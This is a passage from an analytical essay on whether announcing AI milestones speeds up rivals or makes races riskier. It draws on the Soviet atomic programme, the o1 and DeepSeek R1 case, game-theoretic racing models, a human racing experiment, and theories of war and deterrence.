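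Quist also warns that a country may have several adversaries at different stages. An announcement could leave the strongest rival's plans unchanged but still prompt a weaker one to start competing. In AI, the people most likely to doubt a milestone are probably outside the frontier developers, whose researchers can see how fast their models are improving. The main concern may be a sceptical finance ministry that could pay for a much larger programme.

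One complication the model leaves out is that the payoff can change along with the probability. If the first company to reach a milestone captures most of the market, a rival that hears the news may decide that second place is worth only 30. Its expected payoff is then 0.95 × 30 = 28.5, which is below the cost, so it stays out. For a weapon, the news can have the opposite effect, because a government may want the weapon more once an enemy has it.

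The other complication is that rivals search more narrowly mostly because of hints about the approach, which a developer can often leave out of an announcement. Suppose a rival sees five possible approaches, of which one works, and needs a year to test each. Testing them one at a time takes three years on average. The bare news of success still leaves the rival with five approaches to test, though it may persist after three failures when it would otherwise have given up. If the leader also mentions a technique that rules out three of the five, the average falls to a year and a half.

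When a rival does speed up, the harm depends on what the leader does with its time. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that secrecy about weapons technology protects "lead time", and that the lead lasts only if the leading country keeps improving. Even a temporary delay can be valuable. Quist reports the view that obstacles to Brazil's and South Africa's uranium enrichment programmes gave opponents of nuclear weapons in those countries time to gain power and end the programmes. Because those obstacles included secrecy about technical content, the example doesn't show how much delay silence about a milestone would cause.

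### The atomic bomb before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet atomic programme seems at first to support the argument very well, because it was small before Hiroshima and enormous afterwards.

Soviet physicists already believed that a bomb might be possible. The idea of nuclear weapons was known outside secret circles before 1945 (Wellerstein 2014, *Death dust, 1941*). Soviet researchers learned of advancing American and German work from a 1940 *New York Times* article, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly 1995), a summary of a history by David Holloway. In September 1941 a Soviet agent in London reported that a British committee thought it could develop a bomb in two years (Shamberg 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, later supplied a sketch of the American bomb and key information on how to detonate it.

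The Soviet leadership was much harder to convince. Stalin thought nobody could make such a destructive bomb and dismissed the first reports as disinformation. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. Stalin approved a small programme, but in April 1944 its main laboratory employed only 74 people, 25 of them scientists. Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, told Beria that foreign scientists had already achieved "priceless results" while the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory".

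The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, Stalin signed a decree creating a special committee under Beria, with sweeping powers over the Soviet bomb project. "Ask for whatever you like," Stalin told Kurchatov. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the programme.

Public proof of success thus did what years of stolen technical content had not. An enemy can plant a false document on a spy, but nobody could fake the destruction of Hiroshima. For AI, this suggests that an announcement's effect depends on how well outsiders can verify it. A company's statement about an unreleased model is weaker evidence than proofs anyone can check or a product anyone can use. A government that already distrusts American companies might suspect deception, much as Beria did with the reports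 from London.

Hiroshima raised Stalin's estimate of both the probability that a bomb would work and the value of having one. According to Carnegie Quarterly, neither Stalin nor Beria understood before August 1945 how important the bomb would become in international relations. Afterwards, Stalin feared that the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. Holloway thinks Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had kept him informed from the start.

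The end of the war also freed people and materials, which lowered the cost of a large programme. The Smyth Report gave rivals some technical help, within the limits of its 15-scientist rule. All three terms of the inequality therefore changed in the same month, as did the amount of published technical information. The case shows that a dramatic, undeniable success can move a sceptical government to act, but we can't tell from it how much of the response came from feasibility information.

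Historians have a better idea of what espionage contributed. By the best estimates, according to Carnegie Quarterly, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Stolen technical content therefore saved it roughly two or three years. American planners had expected their monopoly to last about a decade, according to a foreword to Shamberg's study, so they greatly overestimated the lead that secrecy was supposed to protect.

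### What silence gave away

A rival may learn something from a government's silence about its progress. Georgi Flerov, a Soviet physicist in the wartime military, noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing new results on uranium fission. He concluded that all three countries had begun secret work on nuclear weapons, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

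The change was easy to see. American scientific bodies had publicly announced "voluntary censorship" of journals, according to a wartime item in TIME, and the *Physical Review* had so little unrestricted research left to publish that it went from two issues a month to one.

Flerov's inference was mostly right. From the missing articles alone, he could tell that governments considered the work important, but not how far any of them had got. He could not have distinguished the American programme, which was on its way to a bomb, from the German one, which had not advanced very far, as Soviet scientists found when they inspected it in 1945.

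The inference also failed to persuade officials, who largely ignored Flerov's letters. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one addressed to him. Shamberg judges that the letter was not decisive but added to the reports already arriving from spies. So silence can alert a specialist without giving a sceptical leader much reason to spend money.

Flerov noticed the silence because researchers had previously published so much. An AI developer that had reported for years how much of its research its models did, and then abruptly stopped, would attract the same suspicion, while one that had never published the figure would reveal much less by withholding it. As with refusals to confirm or deny that secret records exist, silence is most effective when it starts before there is anything to hide. Many frontier developers already keep their training methods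 private, so a rival learns little when they don't publish a methods paper. But they have announced their capabilities often and prominently, so a sudden halt would be conspicuous.

### Helping spies choose a target

An announcement can also help a rival steal technical content, because it shows spies which laboratory has something worth taking. This is true even if the rival was already convinced that the goal was achievable.

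Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific espionage for the Soviet foreign intelligence service, noticed the same gap in the journals as Flerov. He ordered his officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out which centres were doing uranium research and to obtain information from them. A public statement naming Los Alamos would have saved them the first task.

Success also made spying a higher priority. The decree of 20 August 1945 put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence work on uranium and atomic bombs. By October, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria had received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb for Soviet scientists to copy. But Fuchs had reached Los Alamos in 1944, so Soviet intelligence had found the laboratory well before the public knew it existed.

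This argument seems weaker for AI than it was for the bomb, because there are only a few frontier developers and their names and offices are public. Any competent intelligence service will already be trying to penetrate all of them. News of a milestone could still help it set priorities, by indicating which company is ahead and that a finished model now exists whose weights are worth stealing. A post by a named researcher, like Alexander Wei's about the Mathematical Olympiad, narrows the target to a team. Developers can reduce this risk without hiding the milestone permanently, by improving security before they announce it or by leaving out names and dates.

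### From o1 to R1

The best-documented AI case involves two reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days later, on 20 November, and the full model, R1, after 130 days, on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics, and DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training.

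DeepSeek had at least four kinds of help, and only one of them was the knowledge that reasoning models worked. Its success therefore doesn't show that OpenAI gave away a lead of years by revealing that fact.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American Mathematical Olympiad with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. OpenAI also released an early version of o1 to the public immediately, so rivals could test it themselves instead of relying on the company's claims.

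OpenAI also gave hints about its approach. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason productively, and that the process needed relatively little data. Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for training and as it let the model think longer on each problem. Those charts may have been the most useful part of the announcement for a rival deciding whether to invest, because they suggested that more spending would bring further gains.

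Outsiders used the hints right away. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* drew on OpenAI's own paragraph about the training process to explain how the model might work. In October, three of o1's contributors gave a talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), about the model's use of reinforcement learning and how it broke problems into smaller steps and corrected its errors.

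OpenAI published neither the training recipe nor the weights, and it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

A third source of help was prior work, much of it public long before September 2024. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as an extension of a technique from May 2022, asking a model to think step by step to improve its answers. Combining language models with reinforcement learning had been a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. Press reports had also described a secretive OpenAI reasoning project since November 2023. If DeepSeek had doubts, they had probably begun to fade well before the official announcement.

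DeepSeek also had its own training algorithm, GRPO, which it had published in February 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like that in the correct answers, without anyone having to write examples of good reasoning for it to copy.

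*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how DeepSeek applied the algorithm to its existing base model, DeepSeek-V3. The first version, R1-Zero, was trained with simple rules that awarded points for a correct answer or working code and for the right format. It reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers fixed this by starting from thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then alternating reinforcement learning with training on selected examples. OpenAI's announcement contained none of these details. DeepSeek evidently couldn't tell from OpenAI's hints which variants to skip, since it also reported trying two methods that didn't work, scoring each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of possible steps.

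The fourth kind of help, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek's researchers later said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model included text written by AI. Because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, a rival could copy its answers and summaries much more easily than the thinking that led to them. Distillation requires access to a model, so offering access to o1 would have exposed it to distillation even if OpenAI had not announced its scores, whereas announcing the scores without offering access would not have.

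The bare fact of o1's success probably accounts for a small part of DeepSeek's speed. The company already had the algorithm and was building a strong base model, and many other laboratories were pursuing the same idea. It had a preview ready in ten weeks, which suggests that it either had relevant work under way before September or could move extremely fast once it knew what to aim for. DeepSeek may well have put more people and chips on the project because of the o1 announcement, but no public evidence shows when it would have released R1 otherwise.

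OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort is a more recent case that fits the argument better. The rumour that prompted it contained almost no method, yet clearly changed what the company's researchers did. However, they had begun training the model only four days earlier, and might have tried the same problems a week or two later without it.

### How far open-weight models trail

Since R1, analysts have tracked how long it takes for open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, to match the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from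 the research group Epoch AI, had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

These short gaps can't show that announcements help rivals catch up, though they are sometimes taken as proof, because each gap reflects everything a follower can draw on: announcements, published research, its own earlier work, access to chips, staff moving between companies, and distillation. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

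The developers of Kimi and Ergo could read the same announcements, yet by Raschka's figures one trailed the leaders by three months and the other by six. Public news about the leaders' progress doesn't explain that difference.

For this purpose, the gaps also start too late, because they compare public models and leave out the time a closed model spent inside its developer before release. If a company used a model internally for four months and a rival matched it three months after release, the published gap would be three months even though the rival was seven months behind.

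To isolate the effect of an announcement, a researcher would need to compare how quickly rivals reached milestones that developers announced with how quickly they reached similar milestones that developers kept secret. The secret milestones would be very hard to find, and rivals seldom publish when they decided to invest.

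## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

An announcement could change how carefully rivals work even if it didn't help them catch up. A developer that learns a competitor is close behind may skip a month of safety testing to stay ahead, and the competitor may do the same. The best-known version of this concern is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016).

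### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

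A team receives 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts precautions is more likely to win, but the prize is then less likely to be worth having. Armstrong and colleagues consider three assumptions about what the teams know. Under each, they look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

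If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, the smaller of 1 and µ/(en). A small cut in safety helps a team win some races it would have lost, but adds risk to the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. At this level, the two effects balance.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to the smaller of 1 and c/(en − e + 1), where c is its capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. For two teams with enmity 1, that is half the team's capability. Weaker teams therefore take more risks than stronger ones.

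If every team knows every team's capability, only the top team's lead over the second, D, matters. The leader's safety level is then the smaller of 1 and D/e.

To see why, suppose two teams have enmity 1, and the leader has capability 1.0 and the follower 0.8, so that D = 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.5. The follower could beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would prefer a nearly 30% chance of a working system to an enemy's success, which it values at nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.8. The follower could match that score only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain, so it would gain nothing by doing so. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the follower's capability were 0.2 instead, the lead would be 0.8 and the chance of disaster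 20%.

A leader that knew only its own capability of 1.0 would choose a safety level of 0.5 in both cases, because it couldn't tell which follower it faced. Publishing the capabilities therefore raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% when the race is close and lowers it to 20% when the leader is far ahead.

### Why more knowledge can raise the average risk

Whether openness is dangerous on average depends on how often races are close and how much the teams dislike each other. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

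| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the model, the race is always safest when companies don't know even their own capabilities. A secrecy rule couldn't produce that ignorance, because a company that tests its own models knows what they can do. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers who measure each new model on hundreds of tasks are much less ignorant. Restricting news of progress could at most move them from the last column to the one before it, which lowers the risk in three rows, leaves it unchanged in one and raises it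 in another.

In the third row, skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. With private knowledge, the winner takes risks only if its capability is below 2. Since the stronger team wins, both teams must then be below 2, which happens 25% of the time. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever its lead is less than 1, which happens 44% of the time.

In the fourth row the order reverses. With public knowledge, a leader that is more than 0.5 ahead knows it can safely take every precaution, whereas with private knowledge no team takes them all, because it always fears that a rival is just behind.

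Adding competitors strengthens the case for secrecy. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 12% to 27% under public knowledge, but it stays between 4% and 5% under private knowledge. With more teams, the top two are more likely to be close, but the teams are less likely to all be weak.

### What the result depends on

The model has only one prize. AI developers have so far sold similar products side by side, and coming second by three months has still been worth a great deal. The single-prize assumption would better fit a race for a decisive military advantage.

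In the model, the teams' capabilities are fixed, so a team that hears of a rival's progress can't hire, raise money or drop out. It can only change how careful it is. The model therefore leaves out the argument that news of success encourages rivals to invest, and the possibility that it leads them to give up.

The model does not include a regulator. A regulator that could enforce a safety level of at least 0.7 would keep the chance of disaster at or below 30%, however close the race. If a government will impose such a minimum only once it knows what developers have achieved, disclosing their progress to it could lower the risk.

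The model also assumes that teams know from the start exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, so they have nothing to learn about the danger. In practice, an announcement may give evidence that a new capability is dangerous, as Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos's hacking ability did, and competitors may become more careful as a result.

Each team also chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that watch each other over time and can stop for good at any moment. Further development raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end both firms. Once that risk outweighs the proportional gain in profits, each firm wants to stop if the other will. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past this point. If each finds out only after a delay, both go past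 it, and with a long enough delay there are equilibria in which both race until disaster is certain.

Even in this model, faster detection can tempt firms that only half trust each other to each wait for the other to stop first. But the central result goes against the idea that rivals are safer knowing less. Here it helps to know whether a rival is still advancing, while the harm in the older model comes from knowing how close the rival is. A government could, in principle, encourage firms to disclose whether they are still advancing but not how far they have got.

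### How much a small lead matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their two-state version, state i wins with probability

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where k is a state's score, e is here the usual mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the choices approach those in the original model.

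Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on decisiveness (m). In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. When m is low, luck plays a large part and a small cut in safety improves a state's chances only slightly, so even two states that know they are level have little reason to make one. Public knowledge also lets a state that is far behind see that racing is pointless, whereas with private knowledge it might gamble.

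Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. By that test, a race to an AI milestone is the dangerous kind if developers expect to reach it by scaling up known training methods, but not if they need a new idea. This is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

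The model also allows for accidents caused by the loser's work, which seems closer to AI development, where several companies test and use powerful systems at once. In simulations of this case, the risk rises under all three information conditions because each state bears the burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

The historical cases are less convincing than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile build-up of the late 1950s as an example of harm caused by private information. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Accurate public figures might have calmed the Americans earlier. But after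 learning the truth, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so mistaken estimates can't explain most of the build-up.

The race to build the atomic bomb followed a similar pattern. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to promote the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of a rival whose progress is hidden may start a race that continues even after better information arrives.

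### When news of a lead discourages a follower

Economists who study research competitions have looked more closely at the choice that Armstrong and colleagues leave out, whether to keep competing at all. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, analyses a contest with two competitors and two stages, in which nobody knows at first whether the first stage can be completed. News that one competitor has completed it encourages the other by showing that the goal is more likely to be achievable, but also discourages them by showing that they are behind.

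A follower's chance of winning the prize is

chance that the goal is achievable × chance of being first if it is

News of a rival's progress makes a follower more confident that the goal is achievable but less confident of getting there first. Suppose a follower had put both probabilities at 0.5, giving it a 0.25 chance of winning. Once it knows the goal is achievable, it has more reason to try than before unless its chance of being first has fallen below 0.25. Another follower, who had put the probabilities at 0.95 and 0.5, started with a chance of about 0.48, so almost any lead will discourage it. The news therefore encourages followers who doubted the goal was achievable and discourages those who believed it was, provided the rival's lead is large enough to hurt their chances.

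Silence can also discourage competitors. Those who think the goal is achievable start to suspect, when they hear nothing, that someone else is already ahead, while those who doubt it and make no progress conclude that it is impossible. Bimpikis and colleagues show that an organiser who wants as much effort as possible sometimes does best by announcing progress after a delay. A government that wanted to slow a race would have the opposite aim, and would need to know whether its rivals thought the goal was achievable.

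The effect also depends on how similar the competitors' research is. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that reveals that a new technology exists but not how it works, which is very close to announcing an AI milestone. If the two firms' prospects of success are only weakly linked, the follower learns little from the announcement about whether its own research will work, and it may give up to avoid infringing the leader's patent. If their prospects are closely linked, the leader's success makes the follower optimistic, and it invests.

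In American press releases, firms announced pending patents more often in industries where competitors' work was less alike, as predicted. This evidence is about when leaders disclose their progress, and it does not show how followers reacted.

Frontier developers train similar AI systems on similar chips, and patents play little part in their rivalry. Under the model, an AI announcement would therefore usually spur on developers that are behind. Since developers announce their milestones anyway, they presumably care more about attracting customers, investors and recruits than about the risk of encouraging competitors.

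A leader may also disclose results to drive a rival out. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2008) examines a patent contest in which the leading firm sometimes reveals partial results to show that it is committed to the project, even though the results help its rival. In an earlier working paper, Gill writes that firms may publish promising results and keep very good ones secret when competition in the final market is weak. If AI companies behave this way, public announcements are a poor guide to the frontier.

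Timing also affects whether a firm discloses. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, find that a firm that solves a hard first stage early will publish the solution to get the credit, while a firm that solves it late keeps quiet, hoping that its competitor is about to quit. Disclosure in their model includes the solution itself, so the finding about early solvers doesn't carry over to a firm that announces only that it has reached a milestone. The finding about late solvers still applies, because news that the problem is solvable would keep a discouraged rival in the race.

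Learning that it is far behind can make a state more cautious or more dangerous, depending partly on how hostile it is to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Stafford and others, a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A state that expects to lose everything may deploy a dangerous system early instead of giving up. Publishing a large lead should therefore calm a commercial competitor more reliably than a military enemy.

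### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants, recruited online, who competed in a simple race in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The company in front at the end won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

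Each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback, which could wipe out everything a winner or a tied player had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. A player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each expect to earn about 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 units when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 7 when it was 90%.

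The experimenters registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their risk tolerance did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among level players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise have switched half the time would then switch about 65% of the time.

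The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe, the idea that gave the study its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

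These associations were found after the fact, and early choices shape later positions, so these results don't establish that falling behind causes recklessness. The experiment also can't show what secrecy would do, because every participant could see the opponent's last choice, payoff, accumulated risk and position. Testing disclosure would require hiding the opponent's position from some pairs and comparing their choices with those of pairs who could see it.

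Several differences limit how far the findings apply to companies or states. A setback in the game harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm competitors and bystanders. The participants played for only a few minutes and answered to no board, regulator or electorate. Language models are not an obvious substitute for human players either, because the frontier models that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested in the same kind of race followed more extreme policies than people did.

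If the imitation result carries over, news that a competitor is cutting corners would provoke rivals more than news that it is ahead. A developer could then reduce the pressure on its rivals by publishing credible details of its safety testing along with its milestones.

### Whether rivals already race at full speed

A common reply is that leading developers already spend as much as they can raise and release models as soon as they can, so news of a competitor's progress cannot make them move any faster.

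This doesn't answer Armstrong and colleagues, whose model already assumes that teams go at full speed. Each team's capability is fixed in the model, and news of rivals' progress causes harm by changing how many precautions teams take. To rebut the argument, someone would have to show that developers' safety work also stays the same whatever their rivals do, or that developers have no safety work left to cut.

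The reply is more relevant to the worry that news increases investment. It is correct if racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute payoffs of this kind to supporters of racing. Two states get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing always gives a state the higher payoff, so nothing it learns about its rival should change its decision.

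Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject those payoffs because racing also endangers the winner. They deny that a race to human-level general AI was under way when they wrote, and argue that each state's conduct affects whether the other will race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) have since applied the point to China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describing it as not yet "bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, at least one major competitor could still speed up, and a dramatic American announcement could persuade it to do so.

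Company leaders have suggested that their own speed depends on others. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer it. Both companies might still have been going as fast as they could. If so, news of a rival's advance would do little to speed them up, but credible news that rivals had slowed down could slow them considerably.

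If the reply is correct, a competitor's announcement should not change a company's budgets, hiring plans or release dates. A researcher could check this by comparing the company's plans just before and just after the news. The announcement would have to be a surprise, since companies adjust early to news they expect. The comparison would also need to include projects that the announcement doesn't affect, because a new supply of chips or a change in investors' mood can speed up all projects at once. For safety, the most useful measure would be the number of days a company spends testing a model before release. Even if plans at the leading companies did not change, the news could still have brought in new competitors.

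Some evidence shows that news of a rival's progress can change how much a country invests. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviets had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he made the delayed Vanguard satellite project a priority again. An American satellite test failed that December, and the country put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958. From 1964 to 1966, it spent more than 4% of the federal budget on its space agency. The United States had clearly not been going at full speed before Sputnik, so the case is evidence only about rivals with room to accelerate.

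The closest parallel in AI is OpenAI's reaction to the rumour about the Millennium Prize Problems. The rumour changed what OpenAI's researchers worked on but may not have changed the company's total spending. Even a company already working as fast as it can may change its priorities when it hears what a rival has done, and it may take the people and computing power from work that matters more for safety.

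## Hidden progress, deterrence and agreements between states

Unlike a rival company, a government that hears of a foreign AI milestone can threaten war, sabotage a data centre or negotiate a treaty. Its choice depends partly on how much it knows about the other side's progress.

### Why states hide their strength

War is costly, so two governments that agree on how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100. Each could go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning everything. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

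If each state is certain that it would win, however, each values war at $80. No split of $100 gives both sides that much, so they fight. They could avoid war by sharing what they know, but Fearon points out that each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep an advantage in battle. Each state knows this, so it has little reason to believe what the other says about its own strength.

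In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not easily correct the Russians' estimate. They would not have believed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan went to war.

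Like Japan, a state that had secretly automated its weapons research might find that its rivals ignored its strength in negotiations. But the state could prove some AI capabilities more safely than Japan could prove its military strength. For example, anyone can check a published mathematical proof without learning how the model that found it works.

Fearon's other main cause of war is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal, and sharing information does not remove this problem. Suppose that by next year a new AI model will raise one state's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. War next year would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −$10 to its rival, which would then have to accept almost any terms. War now is still worth $30 to the rival. The rising state can promise an even split, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it has the model. *Will competition over advanced AI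 lead to war* applies both causes to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and argues that the commitment problem is the greater danger. If so, full openness about AI progress could still end in war, because the weaker state would know exactly how little time it had.

### When a state should reveal a secret capability

A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call weapons that can stop working once the enemy knows about them clandestine capabilities. These weapons are hard to use for deterrence. They can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about them, the enemy may not believe a claim made without proof, and a demonstration may show the enemy how to counter them. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy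 defence secretary, described the department's policy as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, identify two conditions that make a state more likely to reveal a capability in peacetime: the state could replace the capability if a rival countered it, and the rival seems unlikely to respond effectively.

Their Cold War examples illustrate these conditions. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The programme was hard to replace and seemed fairly easy to counter, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted radio messages to show that the Soviet Union was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This was less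 risky because the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

An AI model that finds software flaws at scale combines both cases, so applying the conditions leads to different conclusions for different facts about it.

| What a government could reveal | Could it replace what it loses? | How easily could the rival respond? | What the conditions favour |
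|---|---|---|---|
| A particular flaw in a rival's network | Perhaps not, if the network has few others | Easily, by fixing the flaw | Concealing |
| The fact that its model finds flaws at scale | Yes, because the model can look for more | With difficulty, because any of its software could be at risk | Revealing |
| The types of system the model breaks into most easily | Only in part | More easily, because it knows where to look | Concealing |
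| The types of system the model cannot break into | No | By moving important work to those systems | Concealing |

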